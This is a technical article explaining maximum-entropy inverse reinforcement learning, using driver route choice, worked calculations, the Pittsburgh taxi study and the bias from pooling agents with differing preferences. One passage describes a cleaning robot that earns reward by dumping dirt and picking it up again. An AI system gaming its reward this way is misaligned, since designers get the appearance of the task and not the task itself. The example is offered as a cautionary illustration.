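# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption that observed agents are alike

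## Inferring what agents want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives a number to what an agent does, higher for what the agent prefers. The method reverses reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes the reward function and a program learns, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a popular version that treats behaviour with higher reward as exponentially more likely. Engineers use such methods to predict where drivers and pedestrians will go, and to teach robots tasks that people find easier to perform than to describe.

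The behaviour often comes from many people. An analyst who fits one reward to all of them assumes they are alike in certain respects, and the fit can go wrong when they are not.

### Drivers, routes and rewards

When a driver crosses town to work each morning, the road segment she is on is the state, and the turn she takes at the next junction is an action. Her trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from home to work. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, so a driver who always takes the highway has a policy, as does one who tosses a coin at each junction. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, a reward, and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. Many versions also include a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

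Nobody wants to write down a separate reward for every road in a town. The usual shortcut is to describe behaviour by a few features, which are measured properties such as minutes travelled, and to put a weight on each. Suppose there are three routes. The highway takes 20 minutes and 2 turns, the avenue 25 minutes and 4 turns, the back streets 30 minutes and 6 turns. The reward of a trajectory is then

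reward = (weight on minutes × minutes) + (weight on turns × turns).

With a weight of −1 on minutes and −2 on turns, the highway scores −24, the avenue −33 and the back streets −42. The highway is optimal, meaning no other route scores higher.

Adding up weighted features is a fairly mild modelling choice if the list of features is long enough. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) points out that an analyst who gives every pair of state and action its own feature can express any reward. A short list is riskier. If drivers care about scenery and the analyst measures only minutes and turns, the weights on minutes and turns will partly reflect the drivers' taste for scenery.

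### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

In the inverse problem, the analyst knows the roads and watches a demonstrator, an agent whose behaviour serves as data, take the highway every day. The analyst then tries to infer the demonstrator's weights.

The pair of weights above fits the choice of the highway, but so do others. Weights of −1 on minutes and 0 on turns fit, as do 0 on minutes and −1 on turns. Weights of −1 on minutes and +1 on turns also fit. A driver with these weights enjoys turning, but the highway still scores highest, at −18 against −21 and −24 for the other routes. Zero on both fits too, because every route then scores zero and the highway is as good as any other.

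This problem is ill-posed, meaning that it has no unique solution. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) used the term "degeneracy" for the large set of rewards that make one observed policy optimal, and proposed picking from that set a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This rule adds no information about the driver. More observation need not help either, and another thousand mornings on the highway would not rule out any of the five candidate rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

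Part of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight doubles every score and changes no ranking. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) therefore advise judging a method by how much true reward an agent would lose by following the learned policy instead of the demonstrator's, rather than by how close the learned reward function is to the true one. This measure requires knowing the true reward, so it works only in experiments where the researcher chose that reward beforehand.

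The remaining ambiguity causes problems as soon as the roads change. If the town opens a tunnel that takes 22 minutes and has no turns, a driver who cares only about travel time will stay on the highway, while one who cares only about avoiding turns will switch to the tunnel, even though the two behaved identically before.

### Why not just copy?

Engineers can avoid having to specify a reward by using behaviour cloning, which trains a program to map states directly to the actions that demonstrators took in them. The program may then fail in states that no demonstrator visited. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must cross a city quickly and has a few example routes to learn from. If it copies the routes, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection but has no guidance at an intersection the expert never saw. If it instead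 learns a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere. Small copying errors also accumulate, because each one takes the robot further from the situations in its data.

Abbeel and Ng compared their method with others in simulated grids of 128 by 128 cells, where a few regions carried rewards that the learner could not see. Their method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrated trajectories. The other methods needed far more. One of them needed more because it repeated the expert's action only in cells it had seen in the demonstrations and moved at random in the rest, which made up most of the grid.

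Arora and Doshi argue that a reward still applies after changes that make a policy useless. If a road becomes slippery, the old list of actions may no longer work, but the driver still prefers to arrive safely and on time. The argument is sound for the true reward, but it holds for an inferred reward only as far as the inference got the relevant weights right, as the tunnel shows.

Designers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a machine's aims from people's conduct. The alternative, writing a reward by hand, is harder than it looks. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each bit of dirt it picks up can score very well by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. Abbeel and Ng report that engineers often adjust rewards by hand until the behaviour looks right, and they doubted that they could write down the reward for "driving well" themselves, even though they were competent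 drivers. In a well-known application that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward, at least for some purposes. They use feature expectations, the average feature totals of the trajectories that a policy produces, with later steps discounted. Because reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected reward is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal expected reward under any weights, including the unknown true ones. If their feature expectations are instead within a distance ε of each other, and the weight vector has length at most 1, their expected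 rewards differ by at most ε.

So it is enough to match the demonstrator's averages. The algorithm starts a list with a random policy and searches for the weights under which the demonstrator beats that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and looks for new weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list. The search stops when the widest margin falls below a chosen tolerance. Some mixture of the listed policies then comes close to the demonstrator's averages. In such a mixture, a random draw at the start of each trip decides which policy to follow.

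The guarantee covers performance but does not cover the weights. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a simulated highway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a careful one and one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies resembled the demonstrations in all five styles, and most of the weights made intuitive sense. An exception was a style that kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars. For this style the algorithm penalised the right lane nearly twice as heavily as the left (−0.51 against −0.28), although nothing in the description of the style favours either.

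Matching feature averages does not determine the behaviour either. Suppose the morning trips average 23 minutes and 3.2 turns. Sending 40 per cent of trips on the highway and 60 per cent on the avenue would give those averages. So would sending 70 per cent on the highway and 30 per cent on the back streets, or any blend of the two splits. All of these earn the same average reward whatever the weights, but the avenue's share of trips ranges from zero to 60 per cent. Ziebart and colleagues objected to feature matching because many policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng had offered no principle for choosing among them.

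### Choosing the least committed answer

The principle that Ziebart and colleagues brought in comes from physics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had published a measure of uncertainty in 1948 that he called entropy. For a probability distribution p over trajectories τ it is

H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ),

where the sum runs over all trajectories. Entropy is zero when one trajectory is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. As Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, recounts, the physicist Edwin Jaynes turned this measure into a general rule of inference in 1957. Someone who knows nothing should give every possibility the same probability. Someone who knows a little should choose, among the distributions that agree with what is known, the one with the highest entropy.

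Jaynes (1968) worked through a case much like the drivers' in *Prior Probabilities*. An impurity atom can sit at any of several sites in a crystal, and experiments have established one average over those sites. Many distributions share that average, and Jaynes describes the one with maximum entropy as spread as evenly as the known facts allow.

Here is the rule applied to the three routes, with natural logarithms:

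| Route | Minutes | Turns | Back streets empty | Avenue empty | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 20 | 2 | 40% | 70% | 55.4% |
| Avenue | 25 | 4 | 60% | 0% | 29.2% |
| Back streets | 30 | 6 | 0% | 30% | 15.4% |
| Entropy | | | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

All three splits average 23 minutes and 3.2 turns. Each of the first two leaves one route empty, although the averages are no evidence that any route is empty. In the last column, each step to a slower route multiplies the probability by the same factor, about 0.53, which is the exponential pattern that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses.

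An analyst uses the rule to assign probabilities, but drivers' actual choices may not match them. Jaynes knew this objection and replied that the principle is most useful when the probabilities and the observed frequencies disagree. If a traffic count found 70 per cent of drivers on the highway, 30 per cent on the back streets and none on the avenue, the analyst would learn that the averages left out something relevant. The avenue might be closed, or the town might have two sorts of driver.

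### Three ways to assume that agents are alike

An analyst can compute the same averages from one driver's mornings or from a thousand drivers' mornings. A pooled fit estimates one reward from the combined data of several agents. It relies on a homogeneity assumption, which is that all the agents share their reward weights, inverse temperature or interaction model. A fit may assume any one of these without the others.

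Agents with the same reward weights dislike an extra minute or a turn equally. Ziebart and colleagues assumed shared weights when they pooled the trips of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers to learn what they called the drivers' "collective utility function". A driver who hates left turns is therefore given the same weight for them as a driver who hardly notices them.

Inverse temperature measures how reliably an agent picks options with higher reward. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as the number grows the agent takes the best option almost every time. A taxi driver and a newcomer may both want the quickest route, but the newcomer will still miss exits. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) observes that real datasets often mix demonstrators of varying skill. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the usual practice ignores these differences and fits one model to all the demonstrations,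 treating them as equally informative, with a rationality parameter (another name for inverse temperature) that is either fixed in advance or estimated along with the reward weights. One person's reliability may also vary. In that paper, a demonstrator gives a second round of demonstrations after being asked to attend to particular features, and the model allows her reliability to differ by feature and by round. Doubling the inverse temperature has the same effect on choices as doubling every reward weight, so behaviour alone may not distinguish a skilled agent from one who cares a great deal.

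The interaction model is the assumed rule for how agents value, predict and respond to one another's actions when they get in each other's way. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle and a pedestrian who cross an intersection towards different destinations. Their rewards are partly aligned, and what each does affects the other. One pedestrian may step out because she expects the car to brake, another may wait until it has stopped, and a third may wave it through because she cares about the driver's delay. Fitting a single interaction model assumes that all three follow the same rule.

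## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward

To fit a reward, an analyst needs the average feature totals of the demonstrations and a description of what the demonstrator could have done instead. The calculation is simplest when each action has only one possible outcome, as when a left turn at a given corner always leads into the same street. It becomes much more complicated when outcomes are random.

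### From averages to exponential probabilities

Write f(τ) for the feature totals of a trajectory τ, and f̄ for their average over the demonstrations. The maximum-entropy rule asks for the probabilities p(τ) that have the highest entropy while meeting two constraints. The model's expected features must equal f̄, and the probabilities must add up to one. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrangian, which multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, called a multiplier, and adds the result to the quantity to be maximised:

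L = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + θ · (Σ p(τ) f(τ) − f̄) + λ (Σ p(τ) − 1).

Here θ contains one multiplier per feature, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up, and λ is the multiplier for the total probability. At the maximum, the slope of L with respect to every p(τ) is zero:

−log p(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0.

Solving for p(τ), with λ chosen to make the probabilities add up to one, gives

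p(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(θ · f(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′.

Z is the partition function. The expression θ · f(τ) is a weighted sum of features, the same form as the reward for minutes and turns, so the multipliers serve as reward weights. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describe them as penalties that enforce the match. A large negative weight on minutes means that the distribution had to move far from an even split over the routes to match the low average minutes in the data.

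Under this formula, trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72. The formula needs no inverse temperature because scaling the weights has the same effect.

### Maximum likelihood gives the same weights

Many analysts meet the method in another form. They suppose that demonstrators really do choose trajectories with the probabilities above, and they look for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The average logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, is

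ℓ(θ) = θ · f̄ − log Z(θ).

To climb towards its peak, the analyst needs its gradient, meaning its slope with respect to each weight. The term θ · f̄ contributes f̄. Differentiating log Z gives Σ f(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z, which is the average of the features under the model itself. So

gradient = observed features − expected features.

At the peak, the gradient is zero and the features match, which was the entropy problem's original constraint. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this equivalence holds generally for distributions with the exponential form.

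The entropy and likelihood arguments lead to the same numbers, but only the likelihood argument assumes anything about how drivers decide. It assumes that they choose as the model describes, which may be wrong.

Suppose a driver has three routes to work, which take 10, 12 and 15 minutes, and she takes them on 60, 30 and 10 per cent of mornings. The only feature is travel time, which averages 11.1 minutes. With a weight of zero, the model gives each route a third of the trips, for an average of 12.33 minutes, so the gradient is 11.1 − 12.33 = −1.23 and the weight must fall. The first three rows of the table show gradient ascent, with each step changing the weight by a tenth of the gradient, and the last row shows the result at convergence.

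| Weight per minute | 10-minute route | 12-minute route | 15-minute route | Model's average | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 12.33 | −1.23 |
| −0.123 | 43% | 34% | 23% | 11.84 | −0.74 |
| −0.197 | 49% | 33% | 18% | 11.57 | −0.47 |
| −0.356 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 11.10 | 0.00 |

At the fitted weight, each extra minute multiplies a route's probability by about 0.70. The model reproduces the driver's three shares almost exactly, but only because those shares lie close to an exponential curve. The fit used only the average, so any split with the same average would have produced the same weight and predicted shares.

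### One peak, but not always one set of weights

Gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. In the example, the slope of the log-likelihood falls as the weight rises, at a rate equal to the variance of minutes under the model, which is never negative. The same holds with many features. Ziebart and colleagues therefore guarantee that gradient methods reach the maximum likelihood when outcomes are certain.

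More than one set of weights can maximize the likelihood. In the earlier example of the highway, avenue and back streets, each step to a slower route adds 5 minutes and 2 turns and multiplies the probability by about 0.53. A weight of −0.128 per minute with nothing on turns produces that factor, and so does a weight of −0.32 per turn with nothing on minutes. The two reward functions give identical probabilities for these three routes but different predictions for the 22-minute tunnel. The minutes-only weights predict about 77 tunnel trips for every 100 on the highway, and the turns-only weights predict about 190.

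Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the method yields unique reward parameters and so resolves the ambiguity of the reward. The method does yield unique route probabilities, but the reward weights are unique only if no weighted combination of the features has the same value on every available route.

Perfectly consistent demonstrators cause another difficulty. If the driver takes the 10-minute route every morning, her average is exactly 10, and no finite weight brings the model's average that low, so the weight keeps falling for as long as the program runs. Analysts usually prevent this by penalising large weights. Ziebart and colleagues used a fitting procedure with a similar effect. They cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that such a penalty amounts to allowing for sampling error in the averages. They also note that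 the bound on this error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so using many more features need not require much more data.

### Computing the expected features without listing routes

The gradient requires the model's expected features, an average over all trajectories. Listing every trajectory soon becomes impractical. For example, a road network with 20 successive stages and two parallel streets at each stage has only 40 streets but more than a million routes.

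Two passes over the map make it unnecessary to list every route. On a small map with three routes, for example, a driver can take a direct 15-minute road from home, or drive 4 minutes to a junction and choose between a 6-minute road and an 8-minute road. The reward weight on travel time is −0.356 per minute.

The backward pass starts at the destination, which gets the value Z = 1. The Z of any other place is a sum over the roads that leave it. Each road contributes its exponentiated reward times the Z at its far end. For the junction this gives

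exp(−0.356 × 6) + exp(−0.356 × 8) = 0.118 + 0.058 = 0.176,

and for home it gives

exp(−0.356 × 4) × 0.176 + exp(−0.356 × 15) = 0.0424 + 0.0048 = 0.0472.

The value at home is the partition function for the whole trip, because it adds up the exponentiated reward of every route, counting each route once. The pass also gives the probability of every turn. At home, the road to the junction contributes 0.0424 of the 0.0472 total, so the driver takes it 90 per cent of the time. At the junction, she takes the 6-minute road 67 per cent of the time.

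The forward pass starts with one driver at home and splits her expected traffic among the roads in these proportions: 0.90 to the junction, from which 0.60 continues on the 6-minute road and 0.30 on the 8-minute road, and 0.10 on the direct road. Multiplying each road's traffic by its minutes and summing gives an expected travel time of 11.1 minutes. The analyst subtracts this from the observed average, adjusts the weight, and runs both passes again.

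Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) describe a symmetrical version in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*. A forward pass sums the exponentiated rewards of all routes from the origin to a road, and a backward pass does the same for all routes from that road to the goal. Multiplying the two sums together and by the road's own exponentiated reward, then dividing by the total for all routes from the origin to the goal, gives the expected number of times a driver uses the road.

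Loops can make Z infinite. Suppose a junction has three loops that lead back to it, each with a reward of −1. Each extra lap multiplies the combined weight of the possible routes by 3 × exp(−1), about 1.10, so Z grows without limit as longer routes are included, even though the driver dislikes every loop. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity modelling, therefore require rewards that rule out such cycles and a destination that travellers are certain to reach. Capping trip length also keeps Z finite, but it excludes some routes.

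### Choosing a whole path or one turn at a time

An older model of imperfect choice assigns probabilities one turn at a time. At each junction, the analyst calculates the best total reward still available after each possible turn and makes the probability of taking that turn proportional to the exponential of the reward.

The two models can predict different route shares on the same map. Ziebart and colleagues use a layout like the small map above, with three routes of equal reward. The path model gives each route a third of the trips. In the turn-by-turn model, the driver first chooses between two equally good options, the direct road and the road to the junction, so each gets 50 per cent of the trips. Trips through the junction then split evenly between the other two routes, so the final shares are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. On the way back, all three roads start from the same place, so the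 turn-by-turn model gives each a third if the driver never doubles back, even though the roads and her tastes are the same.

Ziebart and colleagues object that, under the turn-by-turn model, routes with equal reward can differ in probability and the best policy may not be the most probable one. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues also object on practical grounds that the turn-by-turn likelihood can have local maxima that are not global maxima.

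The path model can also give an implausible split when routes are nearly identical. Suppose the two roads from the junction differ only in which side of a small square they pass. Most drivers would think of them as one route, so a split of 50, 25 and 25 per cent is more believable. The path model counts them as two separate alternatives and predicts that two thirds of the traffic will go through the junction. Tran and colleagues describe several corrections that transport researchers have developed for routes that share streets, including models that let the amount of randomness vary from place to place.

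### When actions have random outcomes

Suppose a driver must choose between an ordinary road and a drawbridge. The road takes 15 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes if it is down and 30 if it is up. Both are equally likely, so the bridge takes 20 minutes on average, and she finds out whether it is up only when she gets there. With a weight of −0.2 per minute, the reward is −3 for the road and either −2 or −6 for the bridge.

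The 2008 method multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of the random outcomes along it:

p(τ) ≈ exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z × (product of the outcome probabilities).

Ziebart and colleagues reached this formula by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same whatever the outcomes. For the bridge, the formula gives 0.5 × exp(−2) + 0.5 × exp(−6) = 0.0689, and for the road exp(−3) = 0.0498. The model therefore predicts that a driver who dislikes delay takes the bridge 58 per cent of the time, even though it is 5 minutes slower on average. The lucky outcome contributes most of the bridge's total because the formula averages exponentials of reward instead of rewards.

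Gleave and Toyer attribute this preference for risk to maximising the entropy of whole trajectories. That entropy includes randomness in the world as well as in the driver's choices, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results.

Snoswell and colleagues found a cleaner derivation of the same formula. Among all distributions that match the observed features, the formula gives the one closest to the world's dynamics. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The derivation makes the formula exact, but the formula still implies an odd attitude to risk. In the resulting distribution, the bridge is down on 98 per cent of the trips that cross it, compared with a true figure of 50 per cent, so the formula in effect describes a driver who can influence the bridge.

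They also showed that the published passes compute the expected features only approximately when outcomes are random, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. In the drawbridge case, the published forward pass would send drivers on with the true 50 per cent chance, but the distribution it is supposed to summarise has 98 per cent. Snoswell and colleagues wrote an exact algorithm and tried it on FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a 16-cell grid and its moves do not always go as intended. They measured how much true value an agent loses by acting on the learned reward, summed over all cells. With 50 demonstrations, the loss averaged 55 for the exact algorithm, against 634 and 597 for two published versions of the original.

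### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed the quantity to be maximised. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent knows when she takes it. The randomness of the world no longer counts, and the driver cannot respond to the position of the bridge before she has seen it. Maximising causal entropy subject to matched features leads to three equations, which researchers call the soft Bellman equations:

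Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + expected V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions available in s

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, Q is the value of an action, V is the value of a state, and π is the policy. A discount factor, if there is one, multiplies the expected V. Replacing the logarithm of a sum with the largest Q gives Richard Bellman's original equation, which is the standard way to compute optimal behaviour. The version here is called "soft" because of this difference. An action slightly worse than the best gets nearly as much probability, while one far worse gets almost none.

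Q for the drawbridge is now the ordinary average of −2 and −6, or −4, compared with −3 for the road, so the driver takes the bridge 27 per cent of the time.

When outcomes are certain, the new model and the path formula give the same probabilities. Each step of a trip has probability exp(r + V(next state) − V(current state)). Multiplying these probabilities cancels every V except the one at the start and the one at the destination, which is zero. This leaves exp(total reward − V(start)), so V(start) is log Z. Tran and colleagues give this argument in full for road networks.

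The gradient is still observed minus expected features, and the two passes work as before, with the backward pass using the soft Bellman equations. Ziebart and colleagues describe the optimisation as convex, which rules out false optima, whereas Gleave and Toyer say it is not convex in general. They are referring to different variables: the problem is convex in the probabilities of whole action sequences, but not in the separate probabilities for each step, because expected features multiply those together. The search over weights still has a single best value in either case.

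The 2010 paper includes a guarantee that predicting with the maximum causal entropy distribution minimises the worst-case prediction error, measured in log probability. The worst case covers all agent behaviour that matches the known feature averages. This is a reason to use the distribution even without believing that people follow the soft Bellman equations.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2010 method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover. They made five imperfect demonstrations of 100 steps each by adding noise to a good controller. Maximum margin planning, a rival method that seeks weights that make the demonstrations score clearly better than every alternative, produced a poor controller because no weights make such noisy flights optimal. A controller optimised for the weights from the causal entropy fit did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost function,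 and often better. In the same paper, they also tried the method on several interacting agents.

Economists had derived nearly the same equations from different assumptions. Their dynamic discrete choice models, which go back to work by John Rust in 1987, describe people who always choose the best option but whose rewards include random shocks unseen by the researcher. If the shocks follow the bell-like extreme value distribution, choices follow the soft Bellman equations exactly. Rawat and Rust call the two models nearly isomorphic. An economist thus attributes a driver's occasional slow route to a good reason missing from the data, while a roboticist might attribute it to a mistake. Tran and colleagues warn that such interpretations fit the same trips equally well but lead to different predictions when circumstances change.

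### Estimating the partition function in large problems

Both passes visit every state, so they need a manageable list of states and known outcome probabilities. A robot arm's positions are continuous, so they can't be listed this way. *Diversity in Action* (2020) identifies the partition function as the hardest part of the method in such settings and lists several ways around it, including sampling trajectories and solving a complete reinforcement learning problem after every change to the weights.

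Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, use only the neighbourhood of each demonstration. They replace the reward near the demonstrated actions with a quadratic curve, a step known as the Laplace approximation. The partition function then becomes the integral of a bell curve, which has a known formula, and the log-likelihood of a demonstration is approximately

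½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

In this expression, g is the slope of the total reward with respect to the actions, H is the reward's matrix of second derivatives, |−H| is the determinant of −H, and d is the number of action variables. The formula gives a high value when the demonstration is near the top of a sharp peak in the reward, where g is small and the reward falls steeply in every direction. For a single steering angle, the formula models the driver's angle as varying in a bell curve around the best one, and the curve is narrower when the reward falls more steeply with error.

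The approximation assumes only that small changes to a driver's behavior would make things worse, so it suits a driver who takes every bend perfectly on a badly chosen route. Levine and Koltun present this as an advantage where human experts find locally good examples easier to provide. But the approximation cannot use the driver's choice of route as evidence about her reward, which would be a handicap in a study of route choice.

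A neural network can replace the weighted sum of features. The gradient keeps its form, with the derivative of the network's output with respect to its parameters in place of the features, but a single best value is no longer guaranteed. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, uses such a network and estimates Z by sampling. It draws trajectories from a policy, weights each one by its exponentiated reward divided by the probability of drawing it, and averages the weights. According to Rawat and Rust, the method also saves time by improving the policy only slightly between reward updates, instead of solving for the best policy each time.

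Adversarial methods avoid the estimate. In generative adversarial imitation learning, one network learns to tell the demonstrator's state–action pairs from those of a policy, while the policy learns to produce pairs that the network can't tell apart from the demonstrator's. This requires neither Z nor the outcome probabilities. Rawat and Rust note that the signal that trains the policy depends on how the training environment behaves, so it can mislead the policy in a new environment. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is meant to fix this by splitting the network's score into a reward and a separate term that absorbs the effects of the environment.

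### The Pittsburgh taxi study

In the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data, recorded from their 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They cut the data into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30 per cent of these as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They fitted the pooled weights to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The 22 features counted miles on each class of road, by type, speed and number of lanes, and turns of each kind. To save time, they compared each trip with only a limited set of reasonably good routes.

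Each model received the start and end of a test trip and had to predict the route between them.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Turn by turn, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Turn by turn, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
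| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path model's lead over its best rival is about one percentage point of distance, which is statistically significant but small. Its gain of 1.06 in log probability is more impressive, because it means the model gave the typical real route almost three times the probability that the turn-by-turn model did. The change of model would therefore help an analyst who needs to know how likely alternative routes are more than one who needs only a single predicted route. The model predicted nearly 80 per cent of the distance correctly, though Rawat and Rust describe this figure as the share of paths. It got at least nine tenths of the route right on just over half of the trips.

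Much of the remaining error came from information the model lacked. When Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion in follow-up work, the shared distance rose to 82.6 per cent and the share of well-matched trips to 61.0 per cent.

The original algorithm did worse in a later test on taxi trips in Porto. Snoswell and colleagues fitted models to 13,551 trips and predicted another 5,808. Their exact algorithm beat a rule that always picks the shortest route. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule, and so did a model with random weights. The drawbridge problem cannot be the cause, because the streets have no random outcomes. The cause may be how the algorithm handles trip lengths, since Snoswell and colleagues say that earlier algorithms worked only for demonstrations of equal length, and Porto's trips ran from 5 to 400 road segments. *Navigate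 Like a Cabbie* ties its backward pass to the destination of each trip, unlike the algorithm in the other 2008 paper. The result is therefore evidence against one published procedure more than against the model.

### How researchers use the method in 2025 and 2026

The method is still used for route choice, now at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system, published in 2024, that learned a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips in Google Maps data and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. They know of no larger published application of inverse reinforcement learning in the real world. *GTG* (2025), a model that generates artificial trips through cities, learns its road preferences with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Tran and colleagues, who searched the transport literature up to August 2026, find good evidence that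 such methods can plan over whole road networks and learn rewards that vary with context. They find much less evidence about how the methods perform after an actual intervention, such as a toll or a closure, or when an analyst applies a reward learned on one network to another.

Other papers often use the 2008 likelihood as a component. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) builds on it to infer which constraints an expert respects. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prefers it to margin-based, Bayesian and adversarial methods, arguing that it copes with imperfect experts and random environments. The argument is sound for imperfect experts, but the claim about random environments fits the causal version better than the 2008 version, which the paper cites.

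He, Han and colleagues (2026) use much the same core method in a system for catching payment fraud, described in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The demonstrators are fraudsters. An action is the next payment, with its card, device, amount and timing, and the state is the history of payments and rejections so far. The reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which records whether the fraudster switched cards but kept the same device after a rejection. The program starts with all weights at zero and compares the average features of real fraud with those of payments generated by its current policy. It raises the weights of features that are too rare in the generated payments, lowers the weights of those that are too common, improves the policy, and repeats. A penalty and a cap keep the weights from growing without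 limit.

The payment company Ant International adds the resulting artificial fraud to the training data of its detectors. In a 30-day trial on live traffic, two detectors that examined the riskiest 2 per cent of payments increased the share of fraud they caught by 3.19 and 2.84 percentage points. The company found 393 additional fraudulent payments and prevented losses of $9,738. The learned reward may not account for all of such a gain. In offline tests on one production detector, adding the artificial payments raised the share of fraud caught by 1.62 points, while repeating real examples of fraud raised it by 1.09.

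## What one reward recovers from agents with different preferences

Ziebart and colleagues pooled trips by taxi drivers without distinguishing who made each one, and the practice has changed little since. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* still writes the likelihood as a plain sum over demonstrations, with no index for who produced each one. If the drivers all have the same reward weights, pooling just adds data, but if their weights differ, the fit still produces a definite set of weights, which may describe none of them.

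### The pooled likelihood averages behaviour

Suppose agent i supplies a share s_i of the recorded trajectories, with average feature totals f̄_i. When all the agents choose from the same options, the pooled log-likelihood per trajectory is

ℓ(θ) = Σ s_i (θ · f̄_i − log Z(θ)) = θ · (Σ s_i f̄_i) − log Z(θ),

where the sums run over agents. This is the formula for one agent, with the data-weighted average of everyone's features in place of one agent's average. The gradient is again observed minus expected features, so at the peak the model's expected features equal Σ s_i f̄_i.

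Now suppose each agent behaves exactly as the maximum-entropy model describes, but with her own weights θ_i. Write m(θ) for the expected features that weights θ produce. With plenty of data f̄_i equals m(θ_i), and the pooled weights θ̂ satisfy

m(θ̂) = Σ s_i m(θ_i).

The fit therefore averages what the agents do and then finds the one set of weights that would produce this average. These weights need not equal the average of the agents' weights, because m is not a straight line. It flattens out as preferences get stronger, since an agent can take a road on at most 100 per cent of her trips.

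### Sightseers on the river road

Two roads into a town differ only in that one has a view of the river. The river road has a feature value of 1 and the other road 0. Half the drivers are sightseers who put a weight of 3 on the view, and the other half put a weight of −1 on it, perhaps because of the glare off the water. The model gives the river road a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−weight)), so the sightseers take it on 95.3 per cent of their trips and the others on 26.9 per cent.

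If both groups drive equally often, 61.1 per cent of all trips use the river road. The single weight that produces this share is log(0.611/0.389), or about 0.45. The average of the two weights is 1, which would put 73 per cent of trips on the river road.

Strong preferences affect the pooled weight less than they affect the average. If the sightseers' weight rose from 3 to 30, the average weight would rise to 14.5, but the pooled weight would rise only to 0.55, because their share of river trips could rise only from 95 to 100 per cent. When all preferences are weak, the pooled weight and the average are nearly equal. For example, weights of 0.3 and −0.1 give a pooled weight of 0.099 and an average of 0.1.

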